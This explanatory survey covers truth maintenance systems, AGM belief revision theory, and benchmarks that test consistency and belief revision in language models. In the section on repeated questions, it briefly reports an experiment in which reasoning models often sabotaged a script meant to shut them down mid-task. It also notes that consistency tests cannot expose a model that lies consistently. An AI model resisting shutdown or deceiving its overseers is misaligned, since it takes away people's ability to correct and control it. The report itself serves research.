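# Truth maintenance and belief revision for consistency in language models

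## Classical methods for keeping beliefs consistent

Research on truth maintenance and belief revision studies how to keep a set of beliefs free of contradiction as the set changes. Truth maintenance began in computer science in the 1970s, when programmers started building systems that store the reason for each belief. Belief revision as a field dates from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Their theory, called AGM after their initials, sets out rules for how a rational agent adds, removes and revises beliefs. Both bodies of research are relevant to language models because these models contradict themselves.

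Suppose a model tells a user that Paris is in France, and later tells a traveller that a weekend in Paris involves no time in France. The second answer denies something that follows from the first. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct contradiction, believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not, as the simplest way for a set of beliefs to be incoherent.

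A model's belief is a statement that it affirms when asked directly and, in a fuller sense, also relies on in related questions and tasks. Its credence is how strongly it holds the belief, which we can read from the probabilities it gives to possible next words or from what it says about its confidence. A set of beliefs is consistent if no belief in it contradicts the others or anything they entail. The set is coherent if it is consistent, the model's credences obey the axioms of probability, and the beliefs support one another. A model is accurate if its statements match the facts. It is honest if what it asserts matches what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.

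A model can be consistent without being coherent, accurate or honest. One that places Paris in Italy, and gives matching answers about currency, trains and the Italian government, is consistent but wrong. Another might affirm that Paris is in France and deny the opposite, which is consistent, but have credences of 0.9 and 0.4 in the two claims, which is not coherent because they should sum to 1. A perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, because truths cannot contradict one another. But a model that gets 95 answers out of 100 right may contradict itself in the other five and still be far more accurate than the model that consistently places Paris in Italy. Honesty doesn't guarantee accuracy or consistency either, since a sincere model can be mistaken or report two beliefs that conflict. A model that asserts the opposite of what it believes can still be consistent, and its assertion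 will be accurate if the belief is false.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle argued in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) that a reasoning program that records the justifications for its beliefs can use those records to keep the beliefs consistent, search more efficiently and explain its conclusions. In the resulting design, a problem solver draws inferences, and a truth maintenance system (TMS) stores them and works out which beliefs the program should currently hold.

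The TMS gives each sentence a node labeled IN (believed) or OUT (not believed). Labeling a sentence OUT doesn't mean believing its negation. The labels come from justifications, which are stored records of which beliefs support another belief. Each justification has an in-list and an out-list, and it is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. The out-list allows defaults of the form "believe this unless there is a reason not to". A node is IN when it has at least one valid justification and its support isn't circular, so two sentences supported only by each other are both OUT.

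*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook example that is used in everything that follows. An agent believes that John was born in Portugal (J), that Pedro was born in Massaguassú (P), and that the two are compatriots (C). If compatriots are people born in the same country, and Massaguassú is not itself a country, then Massaguassú is in Portugal.

In Doyle's system, J, P and C are assumptions, meaning that each has a justification with at least one node on its out-list. C, for instance, stays IN as long as the node "John and Pedro are not compatriots" is OUT. The node "Massaguassú is in Portugal" has a justification with J, P and C on its in-list, so it is IN because all three are IN. If the agent withdraws P, the TMS changes P to OUT and follows the links forward. The conclusion goes OUT because its justification is no longer valid, and the TMS then runs the same check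 on whatever depended on the conclusion. If an old letter had also placed Massaguassú in Portugal, the node would have kept a second valid justification and stayed IN. J and C keep their labels in either case because neither depends on P.

Suppose instead that P stays and the agent opens an atlas, which puts Massaguassú in Brazil (B). The TMS does not yet detect a conflict. The lecture notes in Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* explain that even the nodes for p and not-p are unrelated until someone supplies a justification that connects them. So the problem solver has to add a contradiction node, with "Massaguassú is in Portugal" and B on its in-list. Because both are IN, the contradiction node also becomes IN, which triggers what Doyle called dependency-directed backtracking.

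The system traces the justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it, here J, P, C and B. It picks one as the culprit and uses the others to justify a node on the culprit's out-list. If it picks C, then "John and Pedro are not compatriots" comes IN, justified by J, P and B. That puts C OUT, which puts "Massaguassú is in Portugal" OUT and removes the contradiction. If the atlas turns out to contain a misprint and the agent withdraws B, that justification no longer holds, and C comes back IN without anyone re-entering it.

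The older alternative was chronological backtracking, which undoes the most recent choice first, even if that choice did not contribute to the contradiction. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, imagines a program with 100 assertions in which the 101st reveals a contradiction. The chronological method retracts number 100, tries again, retracts number 99, and so on, whereas a record of dependencies would have identified the few assertions responsible. For a small puzzle with three yes-or-no choices, de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, counted 24 time-consuming computations for brute enumeration and 14 for chronological backtracking, and showed that eight of those 14 were avoidable.

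Shapiro observes that truth maintenance systems are good at finding the set of possible culprits but much less helpful in choosing among them. In the present case, the records would equally have allowed the TMS to throw out the atlas. One system that Shapiro helped to build shows the user all the possible culprits and lets the user decide.

### De Kleer's assumption-based version

Johan de Kleer objected that Doyle's system can hold only one set of beliefs at a time. When it finds a contradiction, it has to choose an assumption to retract before it can continue. It cannot compare two rival solutions, and it has no good way to return to an earlier set of beliefs. He also argued that the system goes too far in avoiding contradictions, because it could still draw conclusions from each of two conflicting assumptions separately, as long as it did not combine them.

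His remedy was the assumption-based TMS, which labels each node with a list of environments instead of IN or OUT. An environment is a set of assumptions, and a node holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the stored justifications. The system keeps each label consistent (no listed environment yields a contradiction), sound (the node holds in every listed environment), complete (every consistent environment in which the node holds contains a listed one) and minimal (no listed environment contains another). A set of assumptions that yields a contradiction is called a nogood, and the system removes it and every environment that contains it from the labels.

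In the Massaguassú example, let the old letter be a fifth assumption, L. The node "Massaguassú is in Portugal" now has the label {{J, P, C}, {L}}, since it follows from the first three assumptions or from the letter alone. The label of "Massaguassú is in Brazil" is {{B}}. To find where the contradiction holds, the system forms the union of each environment in the first label with each environment in the second. This gives {J, P, C, B} and {L, B}, and both become nogoods. Five assumptions make 2⁵ = 32 possible environments, of which the two nogoods and their supersets rule out nine. Of the 23 that remain, the maximal ones are {J, P, C, L}, in which the atlas is wrong, and {J, P, B}, {J, C, B} and {P, C, B}, in which the atlas is right and the letter and one other belief are wrong. The system does not have to choose which assumptions to reject. To find what is true if the atlas is right, it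 takes a set of assumptions that includes B and checks which nodes have an environment in their label that is a subset of it, which is a quick test.

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments. De Kleer's method is practical only because it stores just the minimal ones and because, in the problems he had in mind, contradictions show up early in small sets of assumptions. But DeCoste (1991) found that the labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex, and proposed a way to compress them.

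### AGM theory

AGM theory describes which changes of belief would be rational, but leaves open how a machine might carry them out. This account follows the July 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). An agent's beliefs form a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X.

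There are three operations. Expansion, K + a, adds the sentence a and removes nothing, so that K + a = Cn(K ∪ {a}), and the result may well be inconsistent. Contraction, K ÷ a, removes a along with enough else that a no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ a, adds a and removes whatever it must for the result to be consistent. The Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines the third operation by means of the other two:

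K ∗ a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a

Accepting a means first giving up whatever implies that a is false, and then adding a. All of this is based on the principle of minimal change, that a revision should give up no more than the new information requires.

The six basic postulates for contraction are these.

- Closure: K ÷ a = Cn(K ÷ a). What is left still contains all of its own consequences.
- Success: if a is not a logical truth, then a ∉ K ÷ a. The sentence really goes.
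- Inclusion: K ÷ a ⊆ K. Contraction brings in nothing new.
- Vacuity: if a ∉ K, then K ÷ a = K. Removing what the agent never believed changes nothing.
- Extensionality: if a and b are logically equivalent, then K ÷ a = K ÷ b. Wording makes no difference.
- Recovery: K ⊆ (K ÷ a) + a. Putting a back restores everything that went out with it.

For revision there are six more, some of which have the same names.

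- Closure: K ∗ a = Cn(K ∗ a). The revised set contains all of its own consequences.
- Success: a ∈ K ∗ a. The agent always accepts the new information.
- Inclusion: K ∗ a ⊆ K + a. Revision never adds more than plain expansion would.
- Vacuity: if ¬a ∉ K, then K ∗ a = K + a. Where nothing conflicts, revision is just expansion.
- Consistency: K ∗ a is consistent whenever a is.
- Extensionality: if a and b are logically equivalent, then K ∗ a = K ∗ b.

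Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also showed how to construct a contraction. To contract K by a, their method takes the largest subsets of K that do not imply a (the "remainders"), uses a selection function to choose the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share. They proved that the operations built this way, which they called partial meet contractions, are exactly those that satisfy the six contraction postulates.

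For simplicity, this example treats the geography of Portugal and Brazil as beyond doubt and uses only the three listed beliefs rather than the whole of K. J, P and C together imply ¬B, so when the agent learns B, the Levi identity calls for contraction by ¬B. The largest subsets that do not imply ¬B are {J, P}, {J, C} and {P, C}. If the selection function picks the first, the agent keeps both birthplaces, adds B, and concludes that John and Pedro are not compatriots. If it rates the first two as equally good, only J remains. If it rates all three equally, the agent gives up all three beliefs. In each case the agent accepts B, because the Success postulate requires it, whereas in Doyle's system B was one of four beliefs that could be given up. This requirement makes Success the most contested of the revision postulates, and variants of the theory let the agent reject new information that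 is not credible enough.

The result of a revision therefore depends on the selection function, which the postulates constrain very little. They do not guarantee minimal change in the ordinary sense. An agent can satisfy the AGM postulates for revision even if it drops all its other beliefs whenever a new belief a contradicts its belief set K, so that K ∗ a = Cn({a}). After reading the atlas, such an agent would lose its view about John and Pedro and also its knowledge of arithmetic tables, street names and the rules of chess. Later logicians have had to add requirements of relevance to rule out this behavior.

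Gärdenfors proposed choosing which beliefs to give up using epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature, which explains a great deal, should outrank a single observation. The notation a ≤ b means "a is at most as entrenched as b". The ranking must be transitive. If a implies b, then a ≤ b, because the agent cannot give up b and keep a. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. Sentences outside K rank lowest, and only logical truths rank highest. A belief b in K survives the removal of a (where a is not a logical truth) exactly when a < (a ∨ b). Since a ∨ b is equivalent to "if a is false, then b", b survives when the agent is more firmly committed to that conditional than to a. An agent that has seen both birth certificates, and has only heard at a party that the two men are compatriots, ranks C below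 what the certificates show and gives up C.

### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most criticized of the contraction postulates. It requires that an agent who gives up a belief and then regains it also regain all her other original beliefs. This seems reasonable when the belief is that there is a dollar in her pocket, but suppose she has read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. She then hears that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery now requires her to believe again in both the son and the daughter, even though her only source for those details is the novel.

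The problem arises because K is closed under logical consequence. If K contains "Cleopatra had a son", it also contains the weaker "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". When an agent gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, Recovery requires it to keep this conditional, so if it later learns that she did have a child, it must again believe that she had a son. In a worse example, an agent stops believing that George is a criminal, and therefore that he is a mass murderer, and then learns that he is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, the retained conditional "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer" leads the agent to believe again that George is a mass murderer.

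Dropping Recovery while keeping the other postulates has proved surprisingly hard. A milder-looking postulate, which permits the loss of a belief only if that belief contributed in some way to implying a, entails Recovery when the agent's beliefs are logically closed. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied an operation called severe withdrawal, which avoids Recovery. But under severe withdrawal, for any two beliefs, however unrelated, giving up at least one of them makes the agent lose the other. If a scholar could stop believing that her car is outside and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she could not give up the belief about Shakespeare and keep the one about her car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet found a plausible contraction for closed belief sets that does not satisfy Recovery.

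The alternative is to give up closure. A belief base is a set of sentences, usually finite, that contains only what the agent believes in its own right. Beliefs merely derived from the base are dropped when their support is removed. Recovery then fails, as it should. Suppose the base contains "the coin was tossed" and "the coin landed heads". Removing the first also removes the second, because a coin cannot land heads without a toss, but adding the first back does not restore the second.

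Bases also preserve differences that are lost in closed sets. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their beliefs have the same consequences. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. They had different reasons for believing that she would vote for it, and a TMS stores such reasons.

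Belief bases have a further advantage for a system that is inconsistent from the outset. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language, which leaves an agent nothing to repair. But there are many different inconsistent bases, and an agent can make one consistent by removing enough of its more dispensable members, an operation called consolidation.

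### Repeated revision

The original theory covers a single change. Real agents revise their beliefs repeatedly, but the theory doesn't link the ranking an agent uses before a revision to the one it uses afterward. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four postulates in 1997 to close this gap. Here ⊢ means "implies" and ⊬ means "does not imply".

- DP1: if b ⊢ a, then (K ∗ a) ∗ b = K ∗ b. When the later news implies the earlier news, the earlier news leaves no trace.
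- DP2: if b ⊢ ¬a, then (K ∗ a) ∗ b = K ∗ b. When the later news contradicts the earlier, the later simply replaces it.
- DP3: if K ∗ b ⊢ a, then (K ∗ a) ∗ b ⊢ a. If b alone would have led the agent to believe a, then learning a first must not spoil that.
- DP4: if K ∗ b ⊬ ¬a, then (K ∗ a) ∗ b ⊬ ¬a. If b alone would not have led the agent to reject a, then learning a first must not cause it to.

Under DP1, an agent that first hears that Massaguassú is in Brazil, and then that it is on the Brazilian coast, should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second report. All four postulates are based on an ordering of possible situations from more to less plausible. Learning a may move the situations in which a is true up or down as a block relative to the others, but it should not change the order within either group. Logicians have made many proposals about how far the blocks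 should move, and have reached little agreement.

### What both methods take for granted

The two traditions complement each other. A TMS uses recorded reasons to find the possible culprits behind a contradiction, but it has no principle for choosing among them. AGM theory provides a way to choose, given a ranking of beliefs, but no method for tracing dependencies between beliefs in a working program. In 1998, Shapiro connected the two by treating the advice to lose as little as possible, and to lose the least entrenched beliefs first, as two ways of choosing a culprit. He was struck by how rarely papers in either literature cited the other, and he knew of no working TMS that chose the culprit whose removal would eliminate the fewest other beliefs.

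Neither method can determine which of an agent's beliefs are true. If the agent in the example instead ranks the party gossip above John's birth certificate, it will conclude that John was not born in Portugal. Its beliefs will still be consistent, and its revision will satisfy every AGM postulate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, AGM theory is about consistency and not truthfulness, unlike formal learning theory, which studies how an inquirer can arrive at true beliefs. Shapiro similarly argues that "belief" is a better word than "truth" for what a truth maintenance program maintains, since no such program can guarantee that anything stored in it is true.

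Both methods also assume a good deal about the believer, first that its beliefs are stored as explicit sentences. A TMS has a node for each belief and AGM theory has the belief set K, but a neural network stores numerical weights. A language model produces a sentence only when prompted, and a different prompt may produce a different one. It has no list of beliefs from which to remove an item, and no stored justifications. It can generate reasons for an answer when asked, but nothing guarantees that the answer depended on those reasons.

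Both methods depend on knowing which statements entail which others. In a TMS, the problem solver supplies the entailments one at a time, while AGM theory assumes that the agent already has all of them. Levi made this assumption easier to accept by interpreting K as the set of sentences the agent is committed to believing, including many it has never considered. This interpretation also suits language models, since an answer commits the model to its consequences whether or not the model would affirm them when asked. But it doesn't help find those consequences, which is much of the work for statements in ordinary language. For example, inferring that a trip to Paris is a trip to France requires facts about geography that no logic contains.

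The last requirement is that the computation be feasible. Almeida and Casals, relying on earlier work by Bernhard Nebel, describe AGM revision as co-NP-complete in the worst case, so no known method is fast on every input. Belief sets closed under logical consequence are also infinite. These results concern formal languages. A language model will answer an unlimited number of questions, and even a few thousand of its answers would have far too many combinations to check.

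The probabilities a language model attaches to its answers can serve as weights in weighted MaxSAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each statement so that the total weight of broken constraints is smallest. But these probabilities are not an entrenchment ranking. An entrenchment ranking puts a conjunction level with its weaker conjunct, while the probability of a conjunction is normally lower than that of either part. For example, two independent claims with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81. Gärdenfors also wanted to protect beliefs for what they explain, and a belief can be highly probable without explaining anything.

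### Beliefs and credences in a language model

All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues give the most careful treatment of that question in this literature, and their answer depends on the kind of model. They distinguish the irrational, such as a person who violates a norm by holding contradictory beliefs, from the arational, such as a toaster, to which no norm of rationality applies. So before calling a model irrational, one has to show that norms of rationality apply to it.

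Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that belief has truth as its standard of correctness. Someone who falsely believes she is head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a mass of text. If a model has only been pre-trained, the sole function of its internal states is to get those predictions right. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that these states represent the world, but a false representation that predicted the text well would still fulfill that function. By this standard, the model's states are not beliefs. There is also no reason to demand coherence from the model, because the text it has to model is full of contradictions.

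Further training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the ratings are used to adjust its weights. If the raters reward truthfulness, being true becomes part of the function of the model's internal states, which can then become beliefs. A camera or some other link to the world might have the same effect, as might training text selected for being true. Once the states have this function, the norm of consistency applies to them, since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true.

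The argument is weakest in its step from human ratings to truth. Raters reward answers they believe are true, but also answers they find helpful, concise or elegant, so truth is at best one aim among several. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters reward what they believe is true rather than truth itself, and reply that human perception raises a similar puzzle. That reply is fair, but it leaves open how much truth-seeking is enough. It is also unclear whether a model is a single agent or something that simulates many. The argument supports the conditional claim that coherence norms apply to a model to the extent that its training has made truth part of the function of its states.

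For credences they offer a definition. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to assent ("yes", "sure", "indeed"). Call the sum as(p), and let ds(p) be the corresponding sum for dissent. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and evades with probability 0.2, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Counting only "yes" and "no" answers gives a workable approximation. The calculation excludes the model's comments on its own confidence, such as "I am quite sure", so that they can be checked against the credence. The definition also doesn't require cr(p) and cr(¬p) to add up to 1, because a measure that required this could not detect incoherent credences.

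Hofweber and colleagues borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce for why credences should be coherent, meaning that they obey the axioms of probability. The argument uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.5 in ¬p. Its score is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 if p is true and 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 if p is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, would score better in both cases, at 0.32 and 0.72. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better whatever the truth is, so a believer that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent. Coherent credences can still be far from the truth. Credences of 0 in p and 1 in ¬p are coherent, but they get the worst possible score if p is true.

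In 2024 Hofweber and colleagues held that norms for changing beliefs did not yet apply to language models, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for one. When an engineer retrains a model or alters a stored fact, the model is not responding to a reason. Their conclusion seems less secure for a model that works as an agent, because when it runs a test and reads the result, the result does seem to be evidence, at least while it remains in the text the model is working from. In either case, the norms for beliefs held at a single time still apply, so a model's present beliefs ought to be consistent however it acquired them.

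It is hard to tell whether a given model meets these norms, because its answers may clash either because it failed to be coherent or because it learned accurately from incoherent text. Separating these explanations would require controlling how contradictory the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues report that in a companion experiment with partly synthetic text, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text, and existing methods of updating the model fell far short of an ideal reasoner.

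Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence captures what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers, so it does not work for a model that has learned to lie. Showing that an answer is a lie requires evidence, from outside that answer, that the model believes something else. One can look at what the model relies on in other tasks, which is why the fuller definition of belief includes this, or try to read the belief from activity inside the network. They leave open whether belief independent of a model's text makes sense at all. Until someone settles that question, a test that only compares a model's answers with one another can measure consistency but cannot distinguish an honest model from one that lies consistently.

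## How language models score on tests of consistency and revision

Researchers test a model's consistency by asking it related questions and checking whether all the answers could be true together. The simplest tests keep the information fixed. Tests of revision add new information partway through, then check whether the model changes the answers it should and keeps the others.

### Rewording, negating and repeating a question

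A paraphrase test consists of one question in several wordings. A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France should give the same answer when asked which city is the French capital. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested factual answers this way in 2021. A negation test pairs a claim with its denial, and a model fails by affirming both or rejecting both. A model fails an implication test if it affirms some premises but denies what follows from them. For example, it might agree that all birds have lungs and that a robin is a bird, but deny that a robin has lungs.

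*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) reports implication tests on early Claude and Mistral models. Larger models were somewhat more coherent, although Claude 1.2 was an exception to this trend as the most accurate and coherent of all. Coherence can also be tested on the probabilities a model assigns. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), so a model is incoherent if it gives rain 0.6, wind 0.5, both 0.4 and either one 0.9, because the first two sum to 1.1 and the last two to 1.3. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested models against such identities and found that they often violated them, with systematic errors like those people make.

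A model may also contradict itself when someone repeats a question, because it chooses its words partly at random. But *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a changed answer can have an innocent cause. The question may be ambiguous. In one experiment, reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down mid-task, but most of the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The model may also be indifferent between the options. Models forced to choose which country's citizens to save appear to have preferences, yet GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time researchers offered one.

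Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each of 16 chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, every question 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into mutually incompatible positions. The score for a question is the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers that take position k. The score is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and about 0.20 if one dissents. The 16 models averaged 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

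By contrast, a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure code averaged 0.89 and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. So the test detects gross incoherence, and these recent models show little of it. Graham and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent, because they chose questions on which a contradiction would be hard to excuse. Their main test also compares answers to only one question at a time, so a model could give the same answer 20 times, deny its consequences every time, and still score low.

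### Putting events, places and relatives in order

Comparing answers to different questions is a harder test. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models about every pair in a set of 11 to 51 objects. The models had to say which of two items came first in time, or where two US cities or states lay relative to each other. A kinship task, which required several steps of reasoning, gave ten relations among 11 people in four generations and asked for all the rest.

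Lin and colleagues score the answers about time by drawing an arrow from the earlier item to the later one for each answer. If the answers are consistent, the items can be lined up so that every arrow points forward. A loop makes this impossible. Suppose a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, and orders each pair the same way when asked about its items in reverse. That makes six arrows, and at least two point backward in any line-up. The score is the smallest possible number of backward arrows divided by N(N−1)/2, the highest that this minimum can be for N items. Here that is 3, so the score is 2/3, or 67%. Finding the minimum is too slow for large sets, so Lin and colleagues use an approximation that can overstate the inconsistency but never understate it.

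Their energy-based method works from the other direction. It places the items at positions on a line and moves them to fit the answers as well as possible. An answer that i comes before j adds a penalty of

max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ)

which is zero only if j lies at least one unit beyond i. Consistent answers allow a total penalty of zero. For the loop above the total cannot fall below 6, because the differences in position cancel around the loop and leave a 1 for each of the six answers. The scores from the two methods rose and fell together. When contradictions were rare, either method could repair the answers and recover the true order.

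The table gives some of the results as percentages; lower is better. The three sets of dates have 20 items each. The prompt determines the right answers in the kinship column, so that column shows the percentage the model got wrong.

| Model | Art dates | Ancient dates | Recent dates | Kinship errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 13.7 |
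| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 84.3 |

No model was fully consistent on every task. GPT-4o scored 4.2% on art dates, or eight backward arrows out of a possible 190, and every model of 16 billion parameters or fewer did much worse. Training a model to reason at length before answering explains only part of the gap, since GPT-4o has no such training and still beat o4-mini, a reasoning model, on all three sets of dates. Reasoning helped most with long chains. On an invented map that gave each place's position only relative to the previous place, o4-mini got at most 3% of the comparisons wrong, while GPT-4o got over 72% wrong.

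Some of the bad scores probably have little to do with belief. In one version of the map task, the prompt printed the coordinates of every place, so the model only had to compare two numbers. GPT-4o made no mistakes, but DeepSeek-V3 got 51% of the east–west comparisons wrong and Qwen3-235B got 63% wrong. Yet DeepSeek-V3 was almost perfectly consistent about real American cities, and Qwen3-235B handled the family tree task. Both models can probably compare two numbers, so their errors more likely came from something in the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer.

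A good score also does not mean that the answers are true. A model that reversed every date in history would still score zero, the best possible score, on the three sets of dates.

### Adding or removing a premise

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, an early dataset for testing whether models revise a conclusion. A typical item begins with two premises: if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late. The item then adds a third premise. If this is "If the library stays open then she will study late in the library", it implies that the library might close, so the model should now answer that she may or may not study late. If the third premise is instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, it only adds another reason to study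 late, and the conclusion stands.

Belief-R has 1,074 items in which the model should update its conclusion and 670 in which it should keep it. About 30 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, generally did poorly at revising when they should. Those that were better at updating were often worse at keeping conclusions that still held, and better prompts did little to help. This trade-off is the main lesson for later tests, since a model that always changed its conclusion would get full marks on a test made up only of update items.

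However, a logically valid answer counts as wrong on the update items. Taken literally, the premise about the library contradicts nothing, and the first two premises still entail that she will study late, so AGM theory's Vacuity postulate would require the agent to keep that conclusion. Wilie and colleagues instead based the correct answer on the majority of human readers, who take the remark about opening hours as a further condition. Since the question asks what "necessarily" follows, a model that keeps its conclusion may only be reading the premises literally.

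Later tests avoid this problem by changing the premises openly. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona) adds and removes facts and rules during a conversation, and reports that models often fail to stay logically consistent as they update. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) changes one premise at a time and measures three failures separately: keeping an outdated answer, changing an answer after an irrelevant edit, and falling back on "uncertain".

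Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models Dhanda tested, was right whenever the new premise supported the claim in question but wrong whenever an edit removed the claim's support or added a fact that defeated it. A TMS is designed to withdraw beliefs in such cases. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to everything after the edit, which happened to be correct where the edit had removed support. Phi-4-mini did best, with 95% accuracy before the edit and 85% after it. The models have about four billion parameters or fewer, and each was tested on only 20 or 30 items, so the results identify kinds of failure better than they measure how common each is.

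### AGM-Bench

*AGM-Bench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the first benchmark based on the standards of AGM theory. It has 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios of controlled logical complexity and reports results for seven leading models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It tests for Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Preservation, and uses the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision.

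A tester can check a model against postulates about belief sets by using a list of questions to stand in for the set. The tester asks the questions, supplies the new information, asks again and compares the answers. Success requires the model to affirm the new information. Consistency requires that its new answers not contradict one another. Vacuity requires all the earlier answers to stay the same if the new information conflicts with nothing the model has said. To test Extensionality, the tester repeats the process with a logically equivalent wording of the new information, which should leave the model with the same beliefs. Inclusion allows a new belief only if it follows from the old beliefs together with the new information.

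AGM-Bench's list of six omits closure, the requirement that a belief set contain all its own consequences, which no finite list of questions could establish. It also omits the two supplementary postulates that a full AGM revision must satisfy, which *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) lists after the six basic ones. Under one of these, if an agent would believe a claim after learning a, and would also believe it after learning b, it must believe the claim after learning "a or b".

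According to *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015), "Preservation" can be another name for Vacuity, but AGM-Bench lists the two separately and uses "Preservation" to mean that unrelated beliefs stay stable. This requirement is stronger than the basic postulates, which do not protect unrelated beliefs when new information conflicts with old beliefs.

In an invented test item, a model learns that the one daily ferry to an island leaves at nine and carries bicycles. It then learns that the ferry leaves at ten. When asked for the departure time, the model says ten, not nine, which satisfies Success and Consistency. But when asked whether the ferry carries bicycles, it replies that this is no longer certain because the service has changed. Only the departure time changed, so the model has given up a belief for no reason. This violates minimal change and is, in AGM-Bench's terms, a failure of Preservation.

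A model makes the opposite error, violating Inclusion, when it adds a belief that doesn't follow from its old beliefs and the news. For example, it might learn that the ferry has a new captain and conclude that the fare has gone up. In strict AGM theory, Inclusion only restricts revision when the news is compatible with the agent's beliefs, as it is here. If the news a contradicts the beliefs K, then K + a contains every sentence in the language, so any revision satisfies Inclusion.

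All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. The high Success rate is not clearly a good sign, since a model that believed everything a user told it would get a perfect score. The failures of Inclusion and Preservation are easier to interpret, because no theory of rational belief recommends doubting the claim about the bicycles.

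Under repeated revision, the models made two opposite errors. They kept information that a later message had retracted, and they dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. If a third message said that the ten o'clock departure was a misprint, a model might still answer "ten" and also fail to name the café's owner. The reasoning models handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. A good score on a single revision therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave in a long conversation.

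### BeliefTrack

In BeliefTrack, a benchmark from *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model sees a fixed list of hypotheses and has to report which ones are still compatible with the evidence. A program works out the right set of beliefs at every turn, which removes the doubt found in ordinary conversation, where people can disagree about what a model ought to believe after each message.

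In the rule-discovery task, the hypotheses are rules about three numbers. Suppose there are three candidates: the numbers are in ascending order, their sum is over 10, or the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5. The host says that (3, 8, 1) breaks the hidden rule. That eliminates the second candidate, since the sum is 12. The host then says that (4, 5, 6) obeys the rule, which both remaining candidates allow, so the model's answer should not change. Finally, the host corrects the first result and says that (3, 8, 1) obeys the rule after all. The model must then restore the sum rule and reject the other two. Doyle's TMS would handle the correction the same way, by restoring a belief once the reason against it was removed.

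The circuit-diagnosis task works the same way, with possible faults as hypotheses and instrument readings as evidence. For example, a current in the main line rules out a dead battery and an open switch.

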